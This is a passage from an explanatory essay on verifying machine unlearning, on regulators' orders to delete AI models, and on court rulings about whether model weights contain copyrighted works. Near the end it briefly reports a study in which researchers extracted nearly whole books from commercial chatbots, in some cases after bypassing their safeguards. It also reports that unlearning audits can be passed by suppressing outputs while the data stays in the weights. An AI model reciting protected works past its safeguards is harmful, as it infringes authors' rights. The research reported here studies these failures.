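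*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) gives the best theoretical reply. It bounds how much of the space of possible data could forge a given training step to within a tolerance ε (here a distance between gradients, unrelated to the ε in the definition of unlearning). Under fairly mild assumptions, the volume of this forging data shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions in a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r were 100 and ε were one thousandth, that factor would be 10^−150. A forger would almost never find such a data point by chance and would have to construct it, and an auditor could then notice that it looks nothing like normal data.

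Together, the two replies imply that forgery is difficult, because ordinary documents usually leave too large an error and documents that leave a small enough error are likely to look strange. But the proofs cover only single training steps, and they treat data as points in a continuous space, which suits pixels better than words. *zkUnlearner* (2025) takes a more practical approach, adding defences against two known forging attacks to a cryptographic scheme for proving that unlearning took place.

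All of these replies require the auditor to have the log, the data in it and the weights at each step. Forging a log may well be difficult, but a regulator who receives only the finished model has no log to check, so the original argument still holds in that case.

### Removal, suppression and compliance

An auditor without a log can still test how the model behaves, but Bogen and colleagues warn that this does not test whether the influence of training data has been removed. They distinguish between removing that influence, suppressing certain content in the model's outputs, and complying with a law. People use "unlearning" for all three, although success at one does not guarantee success at another.

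The confusion arose as research moved from classifiers to generative models. Early unlearning research dealt mostly with classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers such as "cat" and "dog". Removing a photograph from the training data might change which answer a classifier gave, but the answer would still come from the list. Generative models can output almost anything, so researchers began to use unlearning to control outputs as well.

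Removal works on specific items that a developer can find in the corpus and cannot target what a model has combined from many sources. It could not have helped the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT accused of murdering his children, but suppression could have. The woman in Lyon might want both. Removing the newsletter could leave her address in the model from another source, and suppressing the address would leave the newsletter's influence in the weights.

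Suppression is also limited because a developer cannot foresee every use of an output. An answer that is harmless in one conversation may be part of a fraud in another. Bogen and colleagues doubt that any unlearning method will deliver full legal compliance, and suggest that policymakers ask what counts as reasonable best efforts. For some material, such as images of child sexual abuse, they think removal may be necessary but still not sufficient.

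So if the law requires removal, a model that no longer gives the address when prompted has passed the wrong test.

### What each kind of test takes on trust

Xue and colleagues divide the available tests into behavioural tests, which examine a model's responses, and parametric tests, which examine its weights or the records of how the weights changed. Both kinds depend on the developer's honesty, but in different ways.

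Some behavioural tests rely on planted data. A photographer could hide a faint pattern in his pictures before posting them, then ask for their deletion and check whether the model still reacts to the pattern. He needs no help from the developer, but he has to assume the developer treats his marked pictures like any others. A developer that spotted the pattern could remove the model's reaction to it and leave everything else the model learned from the pictures. The woman in Lyon cannot use this test, because she planted nothing in the newsletter.

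Membership inference needs no preparation, but the tester has to trust that the responses and probabilities come unfiltered from the model in question. Another type of test checks whether the model has become worse at answering questions about the forgotten data. A worse score is evidence of forgetting only if the developer didn't simply train the model to fail those questions. In studies that Tiwary and colleagues review, researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts by asking in another language or by briefly retraining the model.

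Parametric tests can offer mathematical guarantees, but they require more trust in the developer. A proof that a procedure brings a model within some distance of a retrained one applies only if the developer ran that procedure. Thudi and colleagues therefore want an auditor to verify the procedure as well as the result. An auditor who reruns a training log assumes that the log is genuine, so a forged log can defeat the check.

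An accurate test result can still mislead if the provider chose which results to report. Xue and colleagues warn that providers may present only the tests their models pass. A regulator could prevent this by naming the test in advance, but researchers have not agreed on which test to use.

### Eleven methods and four criteria

In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) asked what evidence a developer could give someone who has requested deletion. They tested eleven unlearning methods on two standard benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE. TOFU contains questions and answers about invented authors, so researchers know exactly what a model learned about them and from where. Its forget sets cover 1%, 5% and 10% of the data. MUSE uses news articles and books. The models were versions of Meta's Llama with one to eight billion weights.

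The researchers judged each method on four criteria. The first two were that a model should forget what it was asked to forget and retain the rest. To score both, they counted how many of the informative words in the correct answer appeared in the model's answer, excluding words already in the question. The third was resistance to leakage: a stranger who sees only the model's responses should not be able to tell which subjects it has unlearned. They tested this by looking for refusals and repetitive text, and by comparing answers about forgotten authors with answers about authors the model had never been trained on.

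The fourth criterion, auditability, is new. For a question x and its answer y, they compare how likely each word of the answer is under the original model θ₀ and the unlearned model θᵤ:

G(x, y) = (1/|A|) · Σ_t [log p_θ₀(y_t | x, y_<t) − log p_θᵤ(y_t | x, y_<t)].

The sum runs over the |A| tokens of the answer, and y_<t means the tokens before the current one. If the original model gave a token a probability of 80% and the unlearned model gives it 2%, that token adds about 3.7 to the sum. The audit score is the probability that a random forgotten answer has a larger average gap than a random retained one. A score of 1 means the gap separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

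None of the eleven methods met all four criteria. These are the verdicts for TOFU's 10% forget set:

| Method | Auditable | Resists leakage | Forgets | Retains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEU | no | yes | no | no |
| DPO | yes | no | yes | yes |
| GradAscent | no | partly | no | no |
| GradDiff | yes | no | yes | no |
| NPO | yes | yes | yes | no |
| PDU | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RMU | yes | no | yes | no |
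| SatImp | no | partly | no | no |
| SimNPO | yes | partly | partly | no |
| UNDIAL | yes | yes | yes | no |
| WGA | yes | no | yes | no |

Ten of the methods damaged what the model was supposed to keep. The exception, DPO, trains the model to say it doesn't know, and an outsider can recognise those refusals.

The verdicts are less stable than the table suggests, because they vary with the size of the model and the size of the request. PDU had a perfect leakage score on the model with three billion weights but only 0.426 on the one with eight billion. With the 1% forget set and the three-billion-weight model, DPO, SatImp and WGA all scored above 0.85 on every criterion. One person's erasure request is closer to deleting 1% of the data than a tenth of it, so the outlook for the woman in Lyon may be somewhat better than "none of eleven" suggests.

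The audit score is weaker evidence than its name implies. Only the developer can calculate it, because the calculation needs both models and the deleted data, so the woman would get the score from the company whose word she already doubts. The developer also chooses among four ways of measuring the gap and reports whichever gives the best score for each method, model and forget set. This choice can decide the result, since GradDiff scored 1.0 on three measures and 0.0 on the fourth. Most importantly, a large gap shows that the developer changed how the model responds to the deleted data, but it doesn't show that the data is gone, because a model that has only learned to refuse can also score 1.

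### A fix that keeps the original model

Tiwary and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy that can follow any of the eleven methods. The first stage, GapWiden, trains the unlearned model further until the average gap on the forget set reaches 6, while keeping the gap on retained data near zero. At a gap of 6, a typical word of the forgotten answer is about 400 times less likely than before. GapWiden trains the model directly on the statistic that the audit measures, so a high score afterwards mostly shows that the training worked.

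Widening the gap also makes leakage worse, so the second stage, GapVeil, hides the gap. The original model drafts every answer, and the unlearned model serves as a detector. If the gap on a draft is too large, the system rejects the draft and has the original model try again without the words that caused the gap. If three more attempts also fail, the system returns whichever draft had the smallest gap.

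Scores on TOFU improved considerably. For the largest model and the 10% forget set, average retention rose from 0.631 to 0.955 and average resistance to leakage rose from 0.753 to 0.993. On MUSE's news articles, average retention fell from 0.569 to 0.380, apparently because the forgotten and retained articles overlapped so much that the system rejected correct answers.

The remedy is an obviously flawed way to honour an erasure request, because the model that learned the woman's address is still running and still writes the answers. This is suppression in Bogen and colleagues' terms, and legally it resembles the output filters that developers already use. Both sets of weights must also stay secret. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that someone who obtained either set could in theory use the engineered gap to extract the data that people had asked to delete, and they advise against using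 the method for models that anyone can download.

The replacement answers can also be false. The original model generated the correct answer that one of the invented authors, Hina Ameen, taught at the University of Karachi. With the remedy in place, the system's output was that she had no ties to any educational institution. A real person in her position could complain that the developer had replaced accurate personal data with inaccurate data. Inaccurate personal data was the subject of noyb's complaints against OpenAI.

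Retraining would avoid these defects, but it would not give the woman proof either. Tiwary and colleagues concede that even "retraining from scratch cannot demonstrate unlearning to an external observer". A properly retrained model would respond to her name as it would to the name of someone absent from its training data, but so would the original model if the developer had hidden her address well.

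## Orders to delete whole models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has several times ordered a company to destroy every model built with people's data, rather than remove the data from the models. Nobody then has to work out what the weights contain. The agency needs to know only which models the company made with the data and whether any of them still exist. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after the court orders that make wrongdoers hand over their profits.

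### Four orders, 2019 to 2023

The FTC first used the remedy in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. The political consultancy had profiled voters with data taken from tens of millions of Facebook users through an app. The FTC's *Final Order* required it to delete the data and "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations" that originated from the data "in whole or in part". The firm had ten days from the order's effective date to delete everything and thirty to swear under penalty of perjury that it had done so. It also had to provide a sworn list of everyone it had shared the data with, and give the FTC access to, and passwords for, computers holding information about its role and assets.

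The order was a poor test of the remedy. According to the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*, the company had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the complaint. There may therefore have been nobody left to make a sworn statement. The app's developer and the firm's former chief executive settled and agreed to delete the data and any work product that came from it.

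Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photos, was still in business when it settled in January 2021. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* describes two allegations against the company. The first was that it used face recognition by default, after saying it would do so only if a user switched the feature on. The second was that it indefinitely kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, after promising to delete them.

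The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum thirty days to delete the deactivated users' photos and ninety to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from Ever's users. Biometric information included ordinary pictures of faces, a definition broader than the alleged wrongdoing. Everalbum could keep its face embeddings, the numbers that describe individual faces, for any user who consented within the ninety days. It had no such option for models, so it had to destroy even a model trained only on consenting users' photos.

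Everalbum had to provide a sworn statement for each deletion and a sworn compliance report after a year. For ten years it had to create records, including everything needed to demonstrate compliance, and keep each for five years. The FTC could demand more sworn reports and documents on ten days' notice, interview any employee who agreed to talk, and send investigators posing as customers. These powers last for twenty years and let the agency question the company's account of what it did, but none of them involves testing a model.

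In 2022 the FTC extended the remedy to children's data. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had marketed a weight management app to children as young as eight and, according to the FTC, collected their health information without their parents' permission. The companies paid $1.5 million in civil penalties, according to the Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc*. The order's definition of the models covered, quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), follows Everalbum's but replaces biometric information with personal information collected from children through Kurbo. The companies again had ninety days to comply. They had to confirm the destruction under oath and file compliance reports.

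The order against the drugstore chain Rite Aid was the first of the four to set substantial requirements for copies held by other companies. Rite Aid had run face recognition on its customers, and the FTC objected to how it used their images, not to a broken promise about collecting them. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which Rite Aid signed in December 2023, gave the company forty-five days to destroy the photos and videos and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom", and to swear that it had done so. Within sixty days, Rite Aid had to identify every third party that had received any of this material, instruct them to delete it and demand written confirmation, which it then had to pass to the FTC. The third parties did not have to confirm under oath, and the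 requirement did not cover government bodies.

### The FTC steps back

The remedy became common under Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to early 2025. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, list General Motors and Amazon among the other companies that had to delete data or algorithms under privacy settlements. They also report that Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference in March 2026 that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He added that all options remained available, but that a remedy had to solve the problem.

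On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas that did not require any deletion. In 2014 OkCupid had given about three million user photos to Clarifai, an AI company, contrary to its privacy policy. The settlement forbids the companies from misrepresenting their data practices. It requires no payment and, as Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) points out, imposes none of the compliance programme duties found in many earlier FTC privacy orders. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data did not require deletion either.

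Clarifai deleted the photos anyway. Tech and Business' *Clarifai deletes 3M OkCupid photos after FTC privacy settlement* (2026) reports that on 7 April the company certified to the FTC that it had deleted both the photos and the face recognition models trained on them. It also told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had not shared the data with anyone else. Rite Aid had to ask its third parties for a similar written confirmation of deletion, but not for an assurance about sharing. Clarifai deleted the photos about twelve years after receiving them, and deletion cannot undo any benefit the company got from the models in that time.

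### What a sworn statement leaves open

An order to delete a model is easier to check than an order to delete data from one only in that a breach is easier to prove. If an investigator finds the model on a server, the sworn statement that it was deleted was false. Failing to find it doesn't prove compliance, because even a large model fits on a portable drive, and copies may remain in back-ups, on an engineer's laptop or with a customer. An executive could honestly swear that every copy is gone and be mistaken.

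The oath still has some value because whoever signs it has a reason to ask the engineers difficult questions, much as directors do before they sign off a company's accounts. A company that breaks a final FTC order also risks civil penalties. But that threat works best on a company that has money and expects to stay in business, and two of the four companies had filed for bankruptcy by the time of their orders.

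A developer could also preserve much of what a model learned without keeping the model. Suppose Everalbum had run its face recognition model on a million properly licensed photographs, saved the numbers it produced for each face, and trained a second network to produce the same numbers. Engineers call this distillation and routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper models. The second network would learn much of what the first had learned from the photos of Ever's users, without processing any of those photos itself.

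Everalbum's order might not cover the second network. It applies to models developed "using" the users' biometric information, and the company could argue that it used only licensed photographs. Rite Aid's order covers anything "derived in whole or in part" from the images, which fits distillation better, as does the word "originated" in Cambridge Analytica's order. But better drafting would not help the FTC detect the second network. Membership inference would not help either, because this network was not trained on any of the users' photos. Investigators might compare its responses with those of the original model, but the company has destroyed the original, as the FTC required.

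The FTC could reduce this last difficulty by having an independent party keep a sealed copy of the model, or at least a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, though its order against Everalbum requires neither. A fingerprint would identify only exact copies, because changing a single weight changes it. A sealed copy would allow comparisons with a distilled or further trained model, but keeping one would mean that the model had not been destroyed.

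Before a company can delete every model built "in whole or in part" with certain data, it has to identify those models, and the FTC also has to trust that it has done this correctly. Everalbum could presumably identify its models easily, because its users' photos came from its own app. A company that has trained hundreds of experimental models on overlapping collections of data may not have kept good enough records to know which ones used the data, and it cannot work this out from the weights.

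### Is deletion out of proportion?

Orders to delete models address a weakness in earlier FTC settlements. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) explains that those settlements let companies keep their algorithms even when they had to delete the data. A company could collect data unlawfully, train a model, delete the data when caught and go on selling the model. Companies usually collected the data to build the model, so losing only the data was hardly a punishment. Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum order a "course correction". Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, compared it to the agency's practice of making companies give up money earned through deceptive marketing.

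Deleting a model also works whether its weights hold copies of people's photos or only general patterns drawn from them, so the FTC can ignore the dispute between Hamburg's regulator and the European Data Protection Board. Deletion completely removes the data's influence from that model, which no approximate unlearning method can yet be shown to do.

But the models in these four orders did narrow jobs, and the data at fault was often central to them. Without Ever's users, Everalbum would have had little to train on. The developer of a general-purpose language model, by contrast, may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars training it on a corpus that is mostly lawful. The phrase "in whole or in part" sets no minimum. If a regulator applied it to the case of the woman in Lyon, the developer would have to delete the entire model because of one cycling newsletter among many terabytes of text.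 Developers also commonly use one model's outputs to help train the next, so an order to delete everything "derived" from the newsletter could include every later model in the line.

Hutson, Whitney and Conrad propose in *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article, that regulators match the remedy to the harm, reserving full deletion for serious cases and ordering targeted unlearning in lesser ones. They argue that even a model that meets the statistical definition of unlearning may retain patterns that affect what it outputs about a person, and they warn against letting incomplete technical fixes replace accountability.

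Proportionality is a sound principle, and regulators are already expected to follow it under European law. But nobody can verify the milder remedy of removing the data from the existing model, since a developer can pass the available tests by suppressing the data instead. Retraining without the data would be a middle course, but it costs nearly as much as deleting the model, and the regulator still has to trust the developer's records of what went into the new corpus.

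Deletion seems clearly the better choice for a small model built mainly on unlawful data, because the company loses little that it was entitled to keep. The threat of deletion may not be credible for a large general model, because a regulator would have to take a product away from millions of users over a small fraction of its training data. The regulator would probably settle for a fine.

### What Anthropic agreed to destroy

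The largest copyright settlement over AI training did not require the developer to delete any models. In 2024 three authors sued Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, alleging that it had downloaded millions of pirated books from two online collections, Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books before fees and costs.

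Under section 2.2 of the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic must destroy all the original files it downloaded from the two collections, "and any copies that originate from the torrented copies". It has thirty days from final judgment to do this and must certify the destruction in writing to the authors' lawyers. The clause does not require an oath or provide for an inspection, and it lets Anthropic keep anything it has a legal duty to preserve. It also expressly allows the company to keep copies it made by scanning books and any copies made from those scans.

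The clause does not mention models. If a model's weights can be a copy of a book, as Cooper and Grimmelmann argue, the phrase about copies that originate from the pirated files might in principle cover a model trained on them. But in a different section of the agreement, Anthropic states that no part of either collection was "in the training corpus of any of its commercially released large language models". If that is true, the argument would not apply to any of the company's commercial models.

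The statement does not cover models that Anthropic trained for research and never released. The authors have given up their claims over those models too, because the legal release covers past training, research and development using the listed books. They can still sue over anything a model outputs and over Anthropic's conduct after 25 August 2025.

One class member, Hale, objected to the settlement and asked for the deletion of Anthropic's models. In July 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the request in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) because deletion went beyond the scope of the settlement and the remedies available under it. The court was reviewing whether the settlement was fair, so its ruling leaves open whether a judge could order a model's deletion after a trial.

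The court also quoted Anthropic's statement about its commercial models, without ruling on whether it was true. The statement is a claim of non-use, which nobody can confirm by examining the weights. The authors had more than Anthropic's word to rely on, because their lawyers had obtained extensive evidence from the company before settling, and the court considered both sides reasonably well informed about the facts.

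Kawrani and Joshi, two law students writing for an Indian law school's technology forum, criticise the settlement for covering the stored files but not whatever the models learned from them. This criticism assumes that the pirated books influenced the models. Anthropic denies that they influenced its commercial models, and the authors' lawyers accepted the settlement on that basis. The criticism is stronger for the unreleased models, because the agreement gives the authors neither a statement about those models nor a remedy.

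The judgment of 20 July 2026 put the deadline for destroying the files in the second half of August. Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026) reports two appeals, but both concern only the lawyers' fees, so neither challenges the duty to destroy the files.

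## Court rulings on whether copyrighted works are inside the weights

The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* left open whether a model trained on a book can itself be a copy of the book. Two courts gave seemingly opposite answers to that question within a week of each other in November 2025. The High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not a copy of the photographs it was trained on, while the Regional Court in Munich held that the models behind ChatGPT did contain copies of German song lyrics.

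Whether a model's weights contain a copyrighted work matters even if a chatbot never displays that work. If the weights contain a song, the developer copies the song each time it loads the model onto another server, even if a filter keeps the song out of the output. If the developer trained that model in Texas, under American law, a company that runs it in Germany is still storing a copy of the song in Germany. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright, and they think the legality of many language models may depend on whether their weights contain copies.

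### The Munich lyrics

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. Its evidence was that people who asked ChatGPT for the lyrics got large parts of them word for word. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), ordinary requests were enough to get this result.

OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on the lyrics, but it argued that the models store no particular item of training data and that their weights reflect patterns learned from the whole corpus. It also argued that users are responsible for ChatGPT's output because ChatGPT produces text only in response to a prompt. OpenAI said that if there was any copying, the European exception for text and data mining allowed it.

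The court compared the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's output and concluded that the songs were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The two sides described the weights differently, but the court held that it did not matter whether the process was called storing, copying or learning patterns, because the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model and thus embodied in it". It also did not matter that the model represents the lyrics as probabilities, because under EU case law something can be a copy even if people need a technical aid to perceive the work in it, as they do with a compact disc.

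Under this theory, according to MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI*, a model can itself be a reproduction if it can regenerate protected content on request. The court thus used the model's output to decide whether the model stored that content. This test is practical because judges can apply it without first working out how a neural network stores a song.

The court also rejected OpenAI's argument about text and data mining. EU law defines mining as automated analysis that generates information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. The court accepted that developers may copy works to analyse them, and may turn the resulting information about word choice or syntax into weights. But it held that these models had memorised the lyrics in full, which went beyond analysis and interfered with the authors' ability to profit from their work. A developer that respected every opt-out could therefore still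 infringe copyright if its model memorised a song. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* reports that the court acknowledged its finding might be a fundamental barrier for companies that build language models.

The court also refused to shift responsibility to users. OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and operated them, and a short request for a song supplies almost none of the words in the answer.

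GEMA won an injunction, damages and a right to information from OpenAI. It lost only a claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. Because the court found infringement in the weights as well as in the output, filtering the output would presumably not be enough to comply. OpenAI would have to stop using the models in Germany or remove the lyrics from them, and nobody could confirm the removal with the tests now available. OpenAI's appeal is pending.

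Some copyright scholars think the court was wrong. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that it misunderstood how machine learning works and mislabelled memorisation as reproduction. The first criticism is weaker because the ruling did not depend on a theory of machine learning, and the court expressly left open how memorisation works. The second is a real legal dispute, because a court could reasonably hold that the copying happens only when ChatGPT outputs the song. On that view, GEMA would still have won on the output but would have had no claim over the weights.

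### The London photographs

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the London company that released Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claims that the model's training and the images it generated had infringed its copyright. Getty had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain, and Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed images. The main remaining claim was secondary infringement, which British law allows against someone who imports or distributes an "infringing copy" made elsewhere. Getty alleged that the infringing copy was the file of weights, which people in Britain could download.

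According to the expert evidence, Stable Diffusion had learned statistical patterns from its training images without storing the images. The court also noted that the weights are much smaller than the training data. The LAION-5B training collection takes up about 220 terabytes and the model's weights take up 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times less. That leaves less than one byte for each of the collection's about five billion images, so the weights cannot contain them all. But they could easily contain a few hundred, and researchers had already recovered the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz from Stable Diffusion.

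The judge accepted that such models can memorise things such as watermarks that recur across many training images. But Taylor Wessing points out that Getty neither alleged nor proved that the model had memorised any of the photographs in the case.

Getty argued instead that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because training it involved copying Getty's photographs. Under British law, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. The judge answered that an infringing copy has to be a copy. She cited *Sony v Ball*, a case about pirated video games, in which a memory chip counted as an infringing copy only while it held the game's data. She was willing to accept that a work can be stored in something intangible, such as the cloud, but on her reading of the evidence, the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy".

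The copyright claim therefore failed, and Getty won only a narrow part of its trade mark case, over watermarks that early versions of the model had added to generated images. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in the week of 9 November 2026. The appeal is narrow, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* suggests, and excludes the claims that Getty dropped at trial. Even so, if Getty won, claimants would need evidence that the developer had copied their works during training, and it would no longer matter whether any of those works could be recovered from the weights.

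### Facts, pleadings or law?

The two rulings differ mostly because the claimants set out to prove different things. GEMA showed the court long passages that the model had produced, while Getty did not claim that the model in its case could reproduce any of its photographs. Taylor Wessing considers the two courts' approaches comparable and attributes the different outcomes to proof.

If the Munich court had heard Getty's evidence, it would have had no reproducible work to point to in the weights, and would probably have rejected the claim about them too. It is harder to predict how the London judge would have ruled on GEMA's evidence. British law treats storing a work electronically in any medium as copying, which could well cover a lyric that a model reproduces on request. But commentary on Mondaq describes a real difference of approach, because the English court concentrated on the data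 as they exist in the model and concluded that weights are a distinct kind of record. A defendant could therefore argue that a model's ability to produce a song doesn't mean the song is stored there. No English court has yet had to decide that point about a model that had clearly memorised a claimant's work.

The evidence was also insufficient in an American case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, which a federal court in California decided in June 2025. The plaintiffs claimed that Meta infringed their copyright by training its Llama models on their books. An expert using prompts designed to make the models recite the books never got more than fifty words and punctuation marks. The judge found that nobody could meaningfully read the books through Llama. He treated recitation as relevant to whether the models harmed the market for the books, and did not rule on whether the weights were a copy.

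Lemley and Cooper think American courts will most likely settle on a functional test under current law, so that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward. They find this unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley discloses that he has represented AI companies in several of these lawsuits, including *Kadrey*.) Cooper had earlier proposed a broader test with Grimmelmann, under which a model is a copy of whatever it has memorised, even if extracting it takes great skill. Under either test, a model contains a copy of a song that ChatGPT recites on request. The tests may differ on a paragraph that a model produces once in a thousand attempts.

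### Like Company v Google

The EU's Court of Justice could settle for the whole Union whether a model's weights contain copyrighted works, but it may well avoid the question in its first case on generative AI. In that case, the publisher Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, accuses Google of training the models behind its Gemini chatbot on the company's articles and of reproducing them in the chatbot's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. A court in Budapest referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about the answers.

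On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the Court of Justice of the EU, recommended that the Court decline to answer the questions about training. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers the questions hypothetical because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles, and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' right covers.

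One disputed answer summarized an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Such a summary is weak evidence about the weights, because Gemini can look up articles on the web. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, presumes that the chatbot used the company's articles to answer users, but finds no support for the assumption that Google trained on them. Like Company therefore lacked GEMA's two advantages, long verbatim passages and an opponent that did not deny the training. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar refers rightholders to the training data summary that the AI Act requires if they want to check whether a developer respected their opt-outs.

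Szpunar addresses the training questions anyway, in case the Court wants to answer them. He thinks the exception for text and data mining generally permits training. He discusses the trained model in the same part of the opinion, and warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional. If the judges follow his main recommendation, they will not rule on the trained model. The Munich appeal court would then have to either decide without their guidance whether weights can be a copy, or refer the question to them itself.

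His advice about the chatbot's answers would be much easier to apply, because a court could compare an answer's wording with the article's, and nobody would have to examine a model. Under it, anyone can repeat facts, but an answer may infringe the publisher's right if it recognisably reuses so much of an article's wording that the reader no longer needs the original, or if the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for instance by circumventing a paywall. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun their deliberations.

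### Measuring memorisation as a probability

A court that asks how easily someone can extract a work needs a measure of difficulty. The usual extraction test starts with a fifty-token prompt, takes the model's likeliest next token at each step, and gives only a yes or no. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a passage that the test doesn't extract may still appear in one conversation out of ten.

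Probabilistic extraction measures how often that would happen. Let x be the fifty-token prompt and y₁ to y₅₀ the tokens that follow it in the original. The probability that the model outputs the whole passage on a single try is

p = Pr(y₁ | x) · Pr(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · Pr(y₅₀ | x, y₁, …, y₄₉).

Each factor is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, given the correct tokens before it. Since there are fifty factors, nearly all of them must be close to 1 for p to be high. If each factor is 91.2%, p is only about 1%.

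If each try has probability p of producing the passage, the probability of seeing it at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For that probability to reach 95%, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). When p is 1%, this is 298.1, so it takes 299 tries.

| Probability of the passage on one try | Average probability per token | Tries for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.6% | 5 |
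| 10% | 95.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 91.2% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 87.1% | 2,995 |

Even the lowest of these probabilities is far too high to be luck. If a model had never been trained on a passage but could guess each token correctly half the time, it would get all fifty right about once in 10^15 tries. Guessing half the tokens correctly would be generous for most novels. A probability of 1% or even 0.1% is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, unless the passage is predictable, like a list of consecutive numbers.

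An auditor with the weights can calculate the probability that the model will output a passage in response to a given prompt by running the text through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of each correct token. A user with black-box access usually has to prompt the model repeatedly to estimate that probability. If 299 tries all fail to produce the passage, the user can say with 95% confidence that the probability is below 1% per try, but only for that prompt and those settings.

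A judge using this measure would still have to decide where to draw the line. Five tries would probably count as straightforward under Lemley and Cooper's test. It is much less clear that 2,995 would, especially since anyone trying needs the preceding fifty tokens of the book and so probably owns a copy already.

### What the models recited

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. In more than 3,000 experiments, they found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part.

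Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* well enough to output the next fifty tokens at least half the time. The figure was 4.4% for Llama 1 65B, a model of similar size that Meta had released about a year and a half earlier. Memorisation also varied by book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, to the same standard.

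These figures depend on the threshold, and 42% understates how much a determined user could extract. When the researchers turned off random word selection, they extracted the whole Harry Potter book almost verbatim from Llama 3.1 70B, starting with only the book's first few words. A passage may have a fairly low probability under random sampling and still appear every time when the model always chooses the most likely continuation.

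The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* found that nobody could read the claimants' books through Llama. That finding is compatible with the recovery of an entire Harry Potter novel from a Llama model, because J. K. Rowling was not a claimant. An expert who tested only Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* would conclude that the model had memorised almost nothing, while one who tested only *Harry Potter* might conclude that it contained a large collection of pirated books. Cooper and colleagues point out that the parties in copyright lawsuits tend to make sweeping claims of both kinds.

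All of these models had public weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) examined four commercial models, whose developers keep the weights private and add safeguards against reciting books. The researchers gave each model a short phrase from the start of a book and asked it to continue. If the answer scored at least 0.6 for similarity to the original, they repeatedly asked for more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 continued the text when first asked. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

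The researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in long, nearly verbatim stretches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. Extraction did not succeed for every book.

The researchers used different settings for each of the four models, choosing those that extracted the most text, so the percentages don't fairly rank how much the models had memorised. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because of its refusals, and the rest of the book may still be in its weights. All four models have since had several successors, which may have memorised more or less.

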